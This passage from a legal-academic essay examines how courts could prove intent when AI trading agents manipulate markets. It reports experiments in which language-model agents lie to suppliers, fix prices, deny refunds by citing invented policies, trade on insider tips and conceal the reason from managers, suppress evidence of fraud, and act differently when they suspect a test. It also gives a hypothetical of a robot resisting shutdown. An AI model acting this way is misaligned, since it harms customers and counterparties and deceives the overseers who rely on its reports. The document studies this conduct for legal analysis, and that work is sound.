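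Two further definitions extend direct intent. An agent that intends an end also intends the steps necessary to reach it. English law takes the same view: a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption still intended to corrupt a public official. The other definition covers side effects, or oblique intent. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) puts it in symbols. If an agent directly intends Y = y by doing a, it obliquely intends a side effect X = x when either of these holds:

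P(X = x | a) > C

P(X = x | a, Y = y) > C

Here P is the agent's estimate of a probability, and C is a threshold that a court would presumably set close to 1. Suppose the owner of a plane hides a bomb on board to collect the insurance, and the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding. The chance that anyone dies is also 1.5%, so the first inequality fails. But the owner gets the money only if the plane explodes, which kills everyone on board, so the second inequality holds.

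The second inequality follows a Law Commission draft and goes further than the jury direction in *Woollin*. It could matter to a trading firm whose staff know that their agent manipulates the market on one day in a hundred and reaches its profit target only on those days. Manipulation is then unlikely on any given day but certain whenever the agent reaches the target.

### Finding an aim by changing the outcome

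One way to identify an aim is to ask what the agent would have done if its action had made no difference to the outcome. If it would have acted otherwise, the outcome was a reason for the action. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, turns this idea into a calculation. It assumes that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff, U. It also needs a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations showing how each depends on the others. An agent that chose a intended to affect an outcome O if, for some alternative a′,

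U(a) ≤ U(a′, with O fixed at the value it would have had under a)

The test treats an outcome O as intended if another action would be at least as good for the agent when O was guaranteed whatever it did. An agent may also have several reasons for acting, and guaranteeing only one of those outcomes might not change its choice. The test therefore looks for the smallest group of outcomes that would change the choice if they were all guaranteed, and counts every member as intended. The agent intends only the best value of O that it thinks possible, so a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation did not intend the death.

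Ashton applies the test to the plane owner, this time with a bomb that always works. The insurance money is worth 100 to the owner, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths are worth k, a negative number. Planting the bomb yields 100 + k. If the money were guaranteed, shopping would yield 101 and the owner would go shopping, so the money was intended. If the deaths were guaranteed but the money was not, shopping would yield only 1 + k and the owner would still plant the bomb. By this test the deaths were not intended, which is why Ashton added oblique intent to the framework.

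This test can imply that an agent intends outcomes it does not believe it can influence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) corrects this flaw by requiring that the agent's decision can affect the outcome and that the outcome affects the agent's payoff. The revised definition covers intermediate steps that nobody assigned. A robot told to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it would skip any of those steps if the result were guaranteed anyway. A trading agent told only to make money can intend a price fall in the same way.

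The definition also has a purely behavioural version, which has been used to infer the intentions of trained agents and language models. An observer changes the environment and watches whether the agent adapts, without needing to know its beliefs. The two versions are guaranteed to agree only if the agent would respond optimally to every such change. This is a demanding assumption, because an agent trained in one market may keep doing what worked there after the reason for doing it has gone.

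### The trading agent's orders, tested

In the earlier example, the trading agent saved $140 on a purchase by placing large sell orders and then cancelling them. Suppose placing the sell orders costs $10 in fees, and leaving them open would cost another $400 on average because buyers would accept some and the firm would sell shares it wanted to keep. The table shows the agent's payoff from three actions, first in the ordinary market and then with one fact changed.

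| Action | Ordinary market | Sell orders do not move the price | Price falls whatever the agent does | Nobody can fill the sell orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just buy | $0 | $0 | $140 | $0 |
| Place sell orders, then cancel | $130 | −$10 | $130 | $130 |
| Place sell orders and leave them open | −$270 | −$410 | −$270 | $130 |

In the ordinary market, the agent places the sell orders and then cancels them. If sell orders do not move the price, or if the price is going to fall anyway, it buys without placing them. Lowering the price was therefore a reason for placing the orders. In the last column, leaving the orders open is as good as cancelling them, so the agent's reason for cancelling in the ordinary market was to avoid selling the shares.

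By contrast, the pension fund that sells shares to pay its members would still sell even if the price fall were guaranteed, because the fall would not give it the cash it needs. The fall is therefore only a side effect of the sale. The calculation separates manipulation from honest trading that also moves prices.

But the answer depends on which alternatives the expert compares. If the only alternative is buying without placing the orders, the agent intended to lower the price but did not intend to avoid selling. If the only alternative is leaving the orders open, it intended to avoid selling but did not intend to lower the price. If the expert includes both alternatives, it intended both. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act requires a purpose of inducing others to trade, whereas the spoofing ban requires an intent to cancel, so the choice of alternatives could decide which charge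 succeeds.

Halpern accepts that intention is relative in this way. In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if the alternative was not working, but only to impress her if the alternative was another job at the same pay. Halpern suggests including the default action and whatever society regards as the moral choice among the alternatives. For a trader, a sensible baseline would be what a law-abiding firm with the same shares to buy would do, though the defence's expert may well propose a different one.

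What a person is found to have intended also depends on which variables the model includes. In a version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a man whose body will stop it before it kills five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person intended only to hit him, but if one variable covers both, the person intended his death. An expert for the trading firm could build a model in which rival software reacts directly to visible orders, with no variable for what anyone believes. That model would show that the agent intended to lower the price, but it could not show any intent to deceive.

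### Agents that act without planning

Some agents trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) use a model of the world to predict the results of their actions and plan ahead. "Model-free" agents instead follow a learned policy that assigns an action to each situation. A model-free trading agent may never have predicted that its sell orders would lower the price, in which case it would not meet Ashton's condition of foreseeable causality. A lawyer might compare it to a sleepwalker, whom the law can excuse under the doctrine of automatism because sleepwalkers are unaware of their actions.

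Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, reject that conclusion. They compare these agents to what Daniel Kahneman called System 1, which is fast, intuitive human thinking. Philosophers generally regard habitual human actions, such as braking at a red light, as intentional. Ashton and Franklin also cite a legal definition under which a person intends an outcome if they want it, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition does not mention planning, and a reward function arguably gives an agent the required desire.

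The comparison with habit is weaker than it looks. Ashton and Franklin rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who counts a habitual action as intentional if the person has conscious access to the intention behind it or consciously formed one in the past. For example, a driver who brakes without thinking once learned why to brake and can explain it if asked. Nobody has shown that a model-free agent meets either condition. Its lookup policy also contains no belief about prices, only a tendency to repeat actions that were rewarded.

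Investigators could avoid this dispute by examining how the agent learned its behaviour. They could train a second copy in a simulated market where sell orders never move the price. If that copy does not learn to place and cancel large orders, the price effect probably explains why the original did. This test would be expensive, but it would show what purpose the behaviour serves without settling whether the agent has a mind.

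Ashton defines ulterior intent as intent to do something later. An agent has it if there is a foreseeable future situation in which it would intend the result, and it is already committed to acting that way if the situation arises. An agent that no longer learns arguably has such a commitment, because its policy fixes its response to every situation in advance. The definition could therefore cover an agent that decides afresh each millisecond, which may otherwise seem to lack the "present intent to always cancel" that Judge Ripple found in Michael Coscia's case.

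A commitment to cancel an offer only if a buyer comes close is conditional, but that may not be a defence. In *Holloway v. United States*, which Ashton discusses, a carjacker argued that he had meant to kill drivers only if they refused to hand over their keys, and the Supreme Court rejected this defence. Other courts have found conditional intent insufficient for particular offenses. An honest market-maker is also committed to cancelling under some conditions, so the conditions themselves would have to distinguish honest from manipulative offers. A change in the share's value is an ordinary reason to cancel, but cancelling because someone is about to accept the offer suggests that it was never meant to trade.

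### From the agent's purpose to human fault

Passing a purely behavioural test of intent cannot establish a guilty mind, because even a thermostat comes close to passing one. It turns on the heating to warm a room, and would not do so if the room were going to be warm anyway. Some scholars, including Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, hold that AI programs have no intentions at all. Under two legal proposals from 2026, the machine is not guilty, but its behaviour can be evidence about the people around it.

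Under Mukherjee and Chang's "operational agency", an AI system's goal-directedness is evidence of human intent, its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what people could foresee, and its safety design is evidence of how much care they took. Investigators would look for this evidence in reward functions, training data, risk scores and test records. A reward function written to get around copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. An instruction to "maximize user engagement at all costs" would suggest recklessness or negligence.

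This is most useful when the unlawful purpose appears in the design. The trading agent's reward was profit, which is lawful, so its goal-directedness is little evidence against the firm. The agent's logs may provide more evidence if they show that it predicted its orders would mislead other traders. Mukherjee and Chang would treat a developer as having constructive knowledge of such predictions, meaning that the developer ought to have known about them. But constructive knowledge is closer to negligence than to the actual awareness that recklessness and fraud require. Mukherjee and Chang would also extend constructive knowledge to risks described in a model's training data, but they leave the courts to decide how far this goes. A language model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of nearly every known fraud, so without a strict limit its developer would have constructive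 knowledge of all of them.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay separate three questions that are often confused. Status is whether an AI system is a legal person, and they think it should not be. Attribution is whether the law should treat the system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose and assign the consequences to a human or a company. Governance covers the regulation, insurance and liability rules that manage the risk. A court could therefore treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional in a contract dispute, without giving the agent any rights, and refuse to treat it as intentional in a criminal trial.

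One proposal for attribution uses five factors: how far the agent acts on its own initiative, whether it persists towards a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. Only the first two are evidence of purpose. Opacity and risk are reasons to hold someone answerable, but it would be odd to treat an agent's act as more intentional because nobody can explain it.

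Two experiments support the factors. In the first, an agent had to build a web server while the researchers introduced missing components, permission errors and corrupted settings. It sometimes gave up, but in 50 trials it never substituted a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences, and some invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

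The first result shows agents persisting towards an assigned goal, and in most disputes about AI agents the assigned goal is lawful. The second is more relevant to fraud because the agents chose false statements as a means to their goal. Gervais and Nay argue that as such findings accumulate, firms will find it harder to deny knowing what their agents might do, and that deploying them in high-risk settings without safeguards could be reckless. They oppose attributing criminal intent to the AI itself because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it, which limits the use of a finding of machine intent in a criminal court.

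### Reasons that the agent writes down

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to offer an easier way to test for intent. Gervais and Nay logged this text in their first experiment and counted how often the agent referred to earlier failures when it changed its approach. If the trading agent had written "push the price down, then cancel before anyone buys", a prosecutor would want to show the jury that text as evidence of intent.

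Coscia's programmer could testify to what Coscia had asked for, but the agent's stated reason is another output of the system under investigation. Training that rewards profit does not necessarily reward accurate explanations, so the agent could write "rebalancing the portfolio" and place exactly the same orders. The reason it gives, whether innocent or incriminating, might have had no influence on the trade.

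Investigators can also test whether the sentence drove the agent's orders by returning the agent to the moment before it traded, replacing the sentence with a different reason, and letting it continue. If it places the same orders every time, the sentence probably did not drive them. If the orders change, the sentence is much better evidence of purpose. The result matters less to a manager's position, because a manager who reads about pushing the price down and leaves the agent running has been warned about what it may do next, even if the sentence does not explain its last trade.

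### What a prosecutor could use

These methods require access that a prosecutor may not have. Investigators need the version of the agent that traded and a simulated market that reacts realistically to large orders. Ashton considers it a huge advantage that people can look inside algorithms, which they cannot do with a human defendant. But a brokerage that rents its model from a developer may be unable to look inside it, and the developer may have replaced the version that traded before anyone complains.

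A prosecutor with access to the agent could show that it placed its orders in order to lower the price, which would answer a claim that they were ordinary trading or a malfunction. The firm could use the same method to show in its defence that the agent would have placed the orders even if they had no effect on the price. Proof of the agent's purpose could decide the case under Diamantis's proposal for attributing intent to companies, but the existing law of fraud and spoofing still requires the prosecutor to connect that purpose to a person.

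The date of the test therefore matters. A result obtained after the trades shows what the agent was doing, but not what anyone at the firm knew at the time. If the firm ran the test before deployment and a manager saw the result, the manager knew that the agent would manipulate the price when that was profitable. This gives firms a reason not to test. Gervais and Nay reply that courts may infer awareness when a firm declines to run readily available tests. Under *Global-Tech*, however, a firm is not wilfully blind if it never suspected its agent, so such a firm could skip the test and remain innocent of any offense that requires knowledge.

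## Experiments in which AI systems manipulate, deceive or collude unprompted

Even a firm that never tests its own agent can read about experiments that others have run. In recent years researchers have put AI systems in charge of simulated shops, contract bids and trading accounts and told them to make money. The systems often lied, fixed prices or manipulated markets without anyone asking them to. How far these results apply to a real firm's agent depends on what the researchers told each system, how often it misbehaved and what changed its behavior.

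### Rival vending machines

The most detailed evidence from 2026 comes from a simulation built by Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models in business settings. In it, a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the work includes managing stock, setting prices, paying daily fees and negotiating with suppliers, some of them hostile. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, usually four models run rival machines at the same location. They can see each other's prices and send each other private emails, money and goods.

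*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails that 13 models sent each other in 20 of these simulated years. Each model started with $500 and tried to maximize its profit. Its instructions told it to run the business profitably, and the researchers found no mention of deception or collusion in the 52 sets of instructions they could search.

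They classified 12.6% of the emails as "misaligned", meaning that they contained a false factual claim, a threat, manipulation, or an attempt to coordinate retail prices or divide up customers. Such emails appeared in all 20 runs. About two-thirds of them contained false claims, mostly about past payments and deliveries. About a fifth, or less than 3% of all the emails, involved collusion. In one of the collusive emails, Claude Opus 4.6, writing under a human name, told Gemini 3 Pro that several operators were already discussing how to keep margins healthy, and proposed prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

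A model was more likely to send a misaligned email when it was short of stock, or when the same rival had recently sent it one. Each condition was associated with about 60% higher odds. Models that earned more when running a machine alone were no more or less likely to send such emails. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, though some models sent too few emails for a reliable figure. Rates differed more between versions from the same company than between companies. The researchers did not vary the conditions themselves, so they do not claim that low stock causes lying.

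Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. Less than two weeks earlier, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had described Opus 4.8 as an improvement on its predecessors, with fewer cartels and no deception that the company could find. A firm that tested its agent on Opus 4.8 and then switched to Fable 5 would have been relying on results that no longer applied.

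The cartels were often unstable. In a July 2026 round, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Each model could identify its rivals as AI systems, but not as particular models. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and according to Reece (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

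Suppliers and customers were victims too. According to Claude World, an unofficial site about Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had bought from other suppliers. The supplier cut its price by 40%. A human buyer who got a discount this way could face a claim for deceit. Futurism reports that in the same test the model steered its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later.

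Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs on a study of 20 models, some running a machine alone and others competing in groups of four. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that models refused refunds by calling defects normal variation or citing company policies that did not exist. The simulation charged the models for the text they generated, so considering each complaint carefully was expensive. Their logs show that they weighed refund requests at first but later dismissed most of them, often without review. Nobody had told them to cut costs this way, and a manager who looked only at the accounts would have seen an improvement.

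### Lies and mistakes

Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the agents' misconduct "was not an accident" and that they did it deliberately to maximise profit. He added that their reasoning logs can sometimes resemble mens rea.

The evidence from the emails is more mixed. Li and colleagues used another AI model to review summaries of the reasoning before each misaligned email. It found no plan to deceive in the reasoning for any of the 131 false-claim emails it checked. For 33 of the 87 misaligned emails of other kinds, it found an explicit wrongful purpose, mostly collusion. It also found 69 emails that looked innocent but followed reasoning in which the model writing them knowingly misrepresented something. The true numbers could be higher, because a summary may leave out part of the reasoning.

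Many of the false claims could have been mistakes. The models made 137 false claims about payments, although they had a banking tool that listed every transaction. In 73% of these cases, the model had looked at the ledger within the previous simulated day. A jury would probably disbelieve a human bookkeeper who called such claims mistakes, but language models can lose track of what they have done. *Vending-Bench*, the 2025 paper that introduced the simulation, describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly assumed that its orders had arrived. It failed to stock the machine, looked for a support team that did not exist, and announced that it was closing the business.

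Li and colleagues give one reason to doubt that the models were generally confused. Senders kept 57% of the promises to send money or goods that they made in misaligned emails, compared with 32% of those in neutral emails. But misaligned emails contained only 58 such promises, and a model that pays a fellow cartel member on time can still misstate an earlier payment by mistake. Rerunning the same moments with nothing to gain from a false claim would better distinguish lies from mistakes. Until someone does this, the experiments provide stronger evidence of purposeful collusion than of purposeful fraud.

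The headline rate of 12.6% is also uncertain. It fell to 11.5% and 10.4% when models from other companies classified the emails, and to 7.4% when the researchers counted only emails that all three models had flagged. But the real rate could be higher. In the only human check, one author labelled 50 emails, and the first stage of classification caught just 57% of those the author considered misaligned.

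### Bids, bargains and inside information

An agent that behaves well at first may not continue to do so. In the *Evolving Deception* (2026) experiment, agents bid against each other for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. Nobody prompted them to deceive. According to a summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), they came to misrepresent their capabilities and won more contracts by doing so. They also wrote justifications for it. A firm that tests such an agent only once, before deployment, learns little about how it will behave after losing many bids. Training may have a similar effect. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception by bargaining agents and warns of the risk when companies train agents to maximise financial gain.

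*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) varied whether agents had permission to lie in a strategy game where they managed industrial, military and ecological resources and could announce future attacks. The agents deceived each other even without permission. Permission mainly increased bluffing and diversion, and had less effect on outright betrayal. This suggests that a firm cannot assume its agent will be honest just because nobody has told it that lying is allowed.

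The best-known experiment on a market offense dates from 2023. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio for an investment firm. They told it that the firm's management disapproved of insider trading, then sent it messages about the firm's poor results, followed by a colleague's tip about an unannounced merger. In the basic version, GPT-4 traded on the tip about three-quarters of the time, and it usually hid the real reason when it reported to its manager. The researchers also varied the instructions, the pressure and the risk of being caught, and found that less pressure made the misconduct less frequent.

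That test shows less about unprompted behaviour than the vending machine tests do, because the researchers supplied both the tip and the pressure. But real traders also receive tips and work under pressure. Manabat (2026) points out in *Artificial Insider* that an AI system faces none of the social and moral constraints, or the threat of punishment, that hold humans back.

Newer models have also put a company's profits ahead of the law. *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime* (2026) gave 16 models the task of maximising a company's profit, then showed them evidence of fraud and violence. Some resisted, but in most instances the models chose to suppress the evidence. In a real firm, this could make intent harder to prove later, because the suppressed evidence may include records that would have shown managers what was happening.

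### Trading programs that discover manipulation

Language models could be imitating the many descriptions of fraud and price-fixing in their training data. But some trading programs that were not trained on text have also learned to manipulate prices, by trial and error.

The experiment closest to the trading agent's fake sell orders is David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022). Byrd first trained a spoofing detector on a simulated trader that was hand-coded to spoof. He then rewarded a second program only for profit in a simulated stock market, and it learned by itself that spoofing was the best strategy. When Byrd used the detector to change its rewards, the program stopped spoofing and still made a profit, though a smaller one than spoofing would have earned.

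In a later experiment, *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), Byrd gave a trading program control of a language model that could post messages that other simulated traders would read. The program learned to adjust the tone of the posts to increase its profits.

Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman studied manipulation of a benchmark, which is a reference price that other contracts depend on. Their simulated trader held such contracts and learned by trial and error how to trade in the market that determined the benchmark. It learned to make trades that reduced its profits in that market but moved the benchmark in its favour, and it gained more on its contracts than it gave up in the market. Each trade was real, so a rule that covers only cancelled orders would have missed the manipulation.

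The training environment can determine whether a program discovers manipulation. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the most profitable strategies, and tested the strategies in a simulated market with 900 other traders. After 15 million simulation runs, the algorithm had found a strategy that made money by amplifying price movements, which Mizuta considers market manipulation. But when Mizuta trained it by backtesting, a common method that replays recorded prices, it could not discover manipulation because its trades had no effect on those prices.

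An agent trained only on past prices is less likely to learn manipulation, but past prices are also useless for testing whether an agent manipulates. Recorded prices don't react to fake orders, so a firm's managers could run years of backtests on an agent that had learned to spoof elsewhere, see nothing wrong, and truthfully say that it had passed every test.

### How two sellers learn to punish price cuts

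Sellers can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. Suppose two shops sell the same bottled water, which costs them $1 a bottle. Every day, 100 customers each buy one bottle from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are the same. Each shop's pricing program can charge either $3.00 or $2.40. If both charge $3.00, each makes a profit of $100 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.40, it gets all the customers and makes $140, while the other makes nothing. If both charge $2.40, each makes $70.

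Cutting the price always pays over a single day, but whether it pays over a longer period depends on how the other shop reacts. In the table, one shop cuts its price to $2.40 on the first day. The other may retaliate by charging the same, and afterwards both go back to $3.00. The last column is the sum of all future profits, with each day's profit counted as worth 5% less than the previous day's.

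| What happens | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Value of all profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shop cuts its price | $100 | $100 | $100 | $2,000 |
| One cuts, and the other does not react | $140 | $100 | $100 | $2,040 |
| One cuts, and both charge $2.40 for one more day | $140 | $70 | $100 | $2,012 |
| One cuts, and both charge $2.40 for two more days | $140 | $70 | $70 | $1,984 |

The price cut is still profitable if retaliation lasts one day, but a shop that expects two days of retaliation does better by leaving its price at $3.00.

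A human shopkeeper could work this out in advance. A Q-learning program, one of the simplest kinds of learning software, has to find it by experience. It keeps a table with an entry for each combination of recent prices and the price it might charge next. The entry is an estimate of all the profit that will follow. After each day the program updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (today's profit + δ × best estimate for tomorrow)

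α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, which is 0.95 in the example, is the weight given to the future. At first the program often picks prices at random, but later it nearly always picks the price with the highest estimate.

Retaliation is easy to learn, because a shop that stays at $3.00 while its rival charges $2.40 sells nothing. Once one program retaliates, a price cut brings the other a good day followed by bad ones. The other program's estimate for cutting then falls toward $1,984, and its estimate for staying at $3.00 rises toward $2,000. The programs also have to return to the high price together, which they may first do by chance. After that, neither program gains by changing its strategy.

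In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three co-authors let two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market, with 15 prices to choose from and no way to communicate. The programs usually settled well above the competitive price and earned most of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price in response, and over the next several periods both returned to their earlier prices. This reaction indicates that the programs had learned that undercutting each other was unprofitable, rather than having failed to learn how to compete. Prices were lower with three or four sellers, but still above the competitive level.

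The code contained a formula for updating estimates but no rule for retaliation, whereas Michael Coscia's programmer had written a rule for cancelling orders.

### Collusion among language models and among traders

Language models do not need the extensive practice that Q-learning programs do. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had models such as GPT-4 set prices in a similar market. They told each model to maximise its long-run profit and showed it past prices and sales, without suggesting that it cooperate with its rival. The models soon reached prices above the competitive level, and their written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. Changing a few harmless-looking phrases in the instructions noticeably changed the prices, so an employee who rewords a prompt could raise prices without realising it.

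Language models can collude by dividing markets as well as by fixing prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which models that could remember earlier rounds each specialised in different products and left the others to their rivals, even though they could not communicate. In *Emergent price-fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post about eight-round auctions, every model tested used a chat channel to negotiate and enforce price floors, with no hint that it should.

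Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that trading programs colluded in a simulated financial market (Fortune, 2025). The programs traded on private information about an asset's value. When one program trades aggressively on this information, it moves the price and reduces what the others can earn, so they all make more if they all hold back. In some conditions, the programs learned to hold back and to punish any that did not. In others, they stopped trading aggressively after a few losses and never learned that it would have been profitable.

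The two mechanisms produce similar profits at other traders' expense, but a rule based on intent might treat them differently. In the first, a program holds back because it would otherwise face retaliation, which is close to what a human cartel member does. In the second, it holds back only because it learned badly, which is hard to call a purpose.

### Objections to the experiments

Economists have criticised the pricing studies because the programs take so long to learn. Calvano's programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods, which would be more than a thousand years at one price change a day. Firms can shorten this by training their programs in a simulation, but the simulation has to resemble the real market. Some manipulation appears to take less practice. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) compared a trial-and-error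 program with a conventional method that had the same amount of data. The conventional method already knew the right model of the market but had to estimate its details from noisy data. When prices were moderately volatile, the trial-and-error program found profitable manipulation even with little data.

The objection has little force for language models because they are already trained before they are used. In the vending-machine emails, misaligned messages were more common early in the year than later.

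A more important limitation is that the simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, with few sellers and often identical software. A 2026 study by Keppo and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, found that collusion among AI agents weakens when the agents differ, as they usually would in real markets. Agents in the vending-machine runs still proposed collusion even though the runs mixed different models, but a proposal doesn't always lead to a lasting cartel, as Sol's price of $2.14 shows. In the Harvard study, three agents formed an alliance they called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which collapsed after one of them caught another undercutting. The experiments are therefore better evidence that agents will try to collude than that customers will pay high prices for long.

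Some researchers worry that the instructions steer models towards the result. Vending-Bench scores only the final bank balance, so honesty helps a model only if it is profitable. Li and colleagues found no instruction to misbehave, but there was also none to behave well. The same is true of the trading firm's order to maximise profit within risk limits. The comparison would be less apt if the firm had told its agent to obey the law and never lie to counterparties. The Vending-Bench figures do not show how much those instructions would help, and Apollo's GPT-4 traded on the tip despite knowing that management disapproved.

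A model may misbehave in these experiments because it suspects a test, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Elsewhere it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs thinks awareness of the simulation often helped the model justify what it did.

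If so, the same model might behave better with real customers. It might also behave worse, since a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company tentatively suggests that the model avoids misconduct that others could easily detect, and does not much consider how harmful it is. That is a guess from one set of simulations, but it would be bad news for regulators, because tacit collusion and small lies in negotiation are among the hardest offenses to detect. Tests can also cause real harm, as the 2026 break-ins by AI agents under evaluation showed.

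### What a firm could have foreseen

By the end of 2026, a firm that tells an agent only to make money can hardly claim it could not foresee that the agent might lie to a supplier or propose fixing prices. Lawyers already use the research this way. Ropes & Gray's article on AI and market manipulation cites studies in which agents found collusive and manipulative strategies without human direction. A victim who sues for negligence could use the same studies to argue that a careful firm would have monitored its agent's messages.

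Proving a guilty mind from these experiments is much harder, since even recklessness requires awareness of the risk. The fact that researchers in Massachusetts published a study does not show that anyone at a trading firm in London read it. Even a manager who had read it would have learned how other models behaved in a different job. The results for the vending-machine emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular agent will behave.

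If 8% of an agent's emails contained a false claim, roughly the share in the vending-machine study, and each email were independent, the chance of sending 100 emails without a false claim would be about 1 in 4,000. The real chance would be higher because the emails are not independent: misconduct tends to provoke more misconduct. Still, a manager who knew that the 8% rate applied to the firm's own agent would be close to certain that it would mislead somebody within the year, while one who knew only that such rates had appeared in simulations would be aware of a possibility.

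Soltes suggests that the simplest solution may be to hold managers responsible for what the agents they oversee do, assuming that they will supervise them. But he notes that an autonomous agent loses much of its benefit if a human has to check every decision. A prosecutor would still need the firm's own records to prove what the managers knew. If an engineer had emailed the head of trading to warn that the firm's agent runs on a model that formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, that email would be far better evidence than the published result.

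## Experiments on how people delegate to machines and judge them

A firm's records also contain the instructions its staff gave the agent. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people instruct a machine when a lie would earn them money. Other researchers have asked members of the public, who are potential jurors, what they think of a machine that lies or causes harm.

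### Cheating at dice

Köbis and colleagues used a task that appears in hundreds of earlier studies of honesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents. One who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and each group instructed it in a different way.

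| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered ten results | 95% |
| A program with explicit rules | Chose the number to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| A program with examples | Picked training data in which the reports were accurate, sometimes too high, or always six | About 50% |
| A program with a vague goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

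A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

The researchers had not expected explicit rules to reduce honesty so much. A quarter of the people who wrote rules told the program to report false numbers, even though this left a clear record of the instruction and could earn them at most 25 cents.

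The 15% figure for the dial needs more caution, because it is only a rough guide to how many people wanted to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who picked at random would have counted as a cheat six times out of seven. Carelessness probably does not explain the whole drop, though, because most of the people who wrote rules were careful enough to match all six numbers correctly.

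### What a vague goal reveals about intent

In this experiment, a court could treat someone who turned a dial to "maximize profit" like someone who wrote "when the die shows one, report six," even though only the second explicitly ordered a false report. The rolls were fixed, and the only way to earn more was to misreport them, so a participant who understood the task and chose maximum profit knew that false reports were virtually certain.

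The type of instruction that went with the most cheating is worded much like a trading firm's order to its agent to maximise profit. The agent can obey that order honestly, so the order alone seldom proves an intent to defraud. A prosecutor would therefore learn less from this type of instruction than from the others.

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions encourage cheating because people can benefit from a lie without spelling it out, and so don't feel dishonest. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The researchers asked participants about guilt and responsibility but found no clear pattern in the answers. The explanation matters in criminal law because it bears on whether a manager who gives a vague order is wilfully blind or merely thoughtless, and both kinds of manager might choose the same setting on the dial.

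The stakes were also tiny, and nobody risked losing a job or being prosecuted. Cheating on the die-roll task does predict some dishonesty outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. But 85% is not a reliable estimate of how many trading managers would choose a dishonest setting, because they have much more to gain and lose.

### Dishonest orders, obeyed and refused

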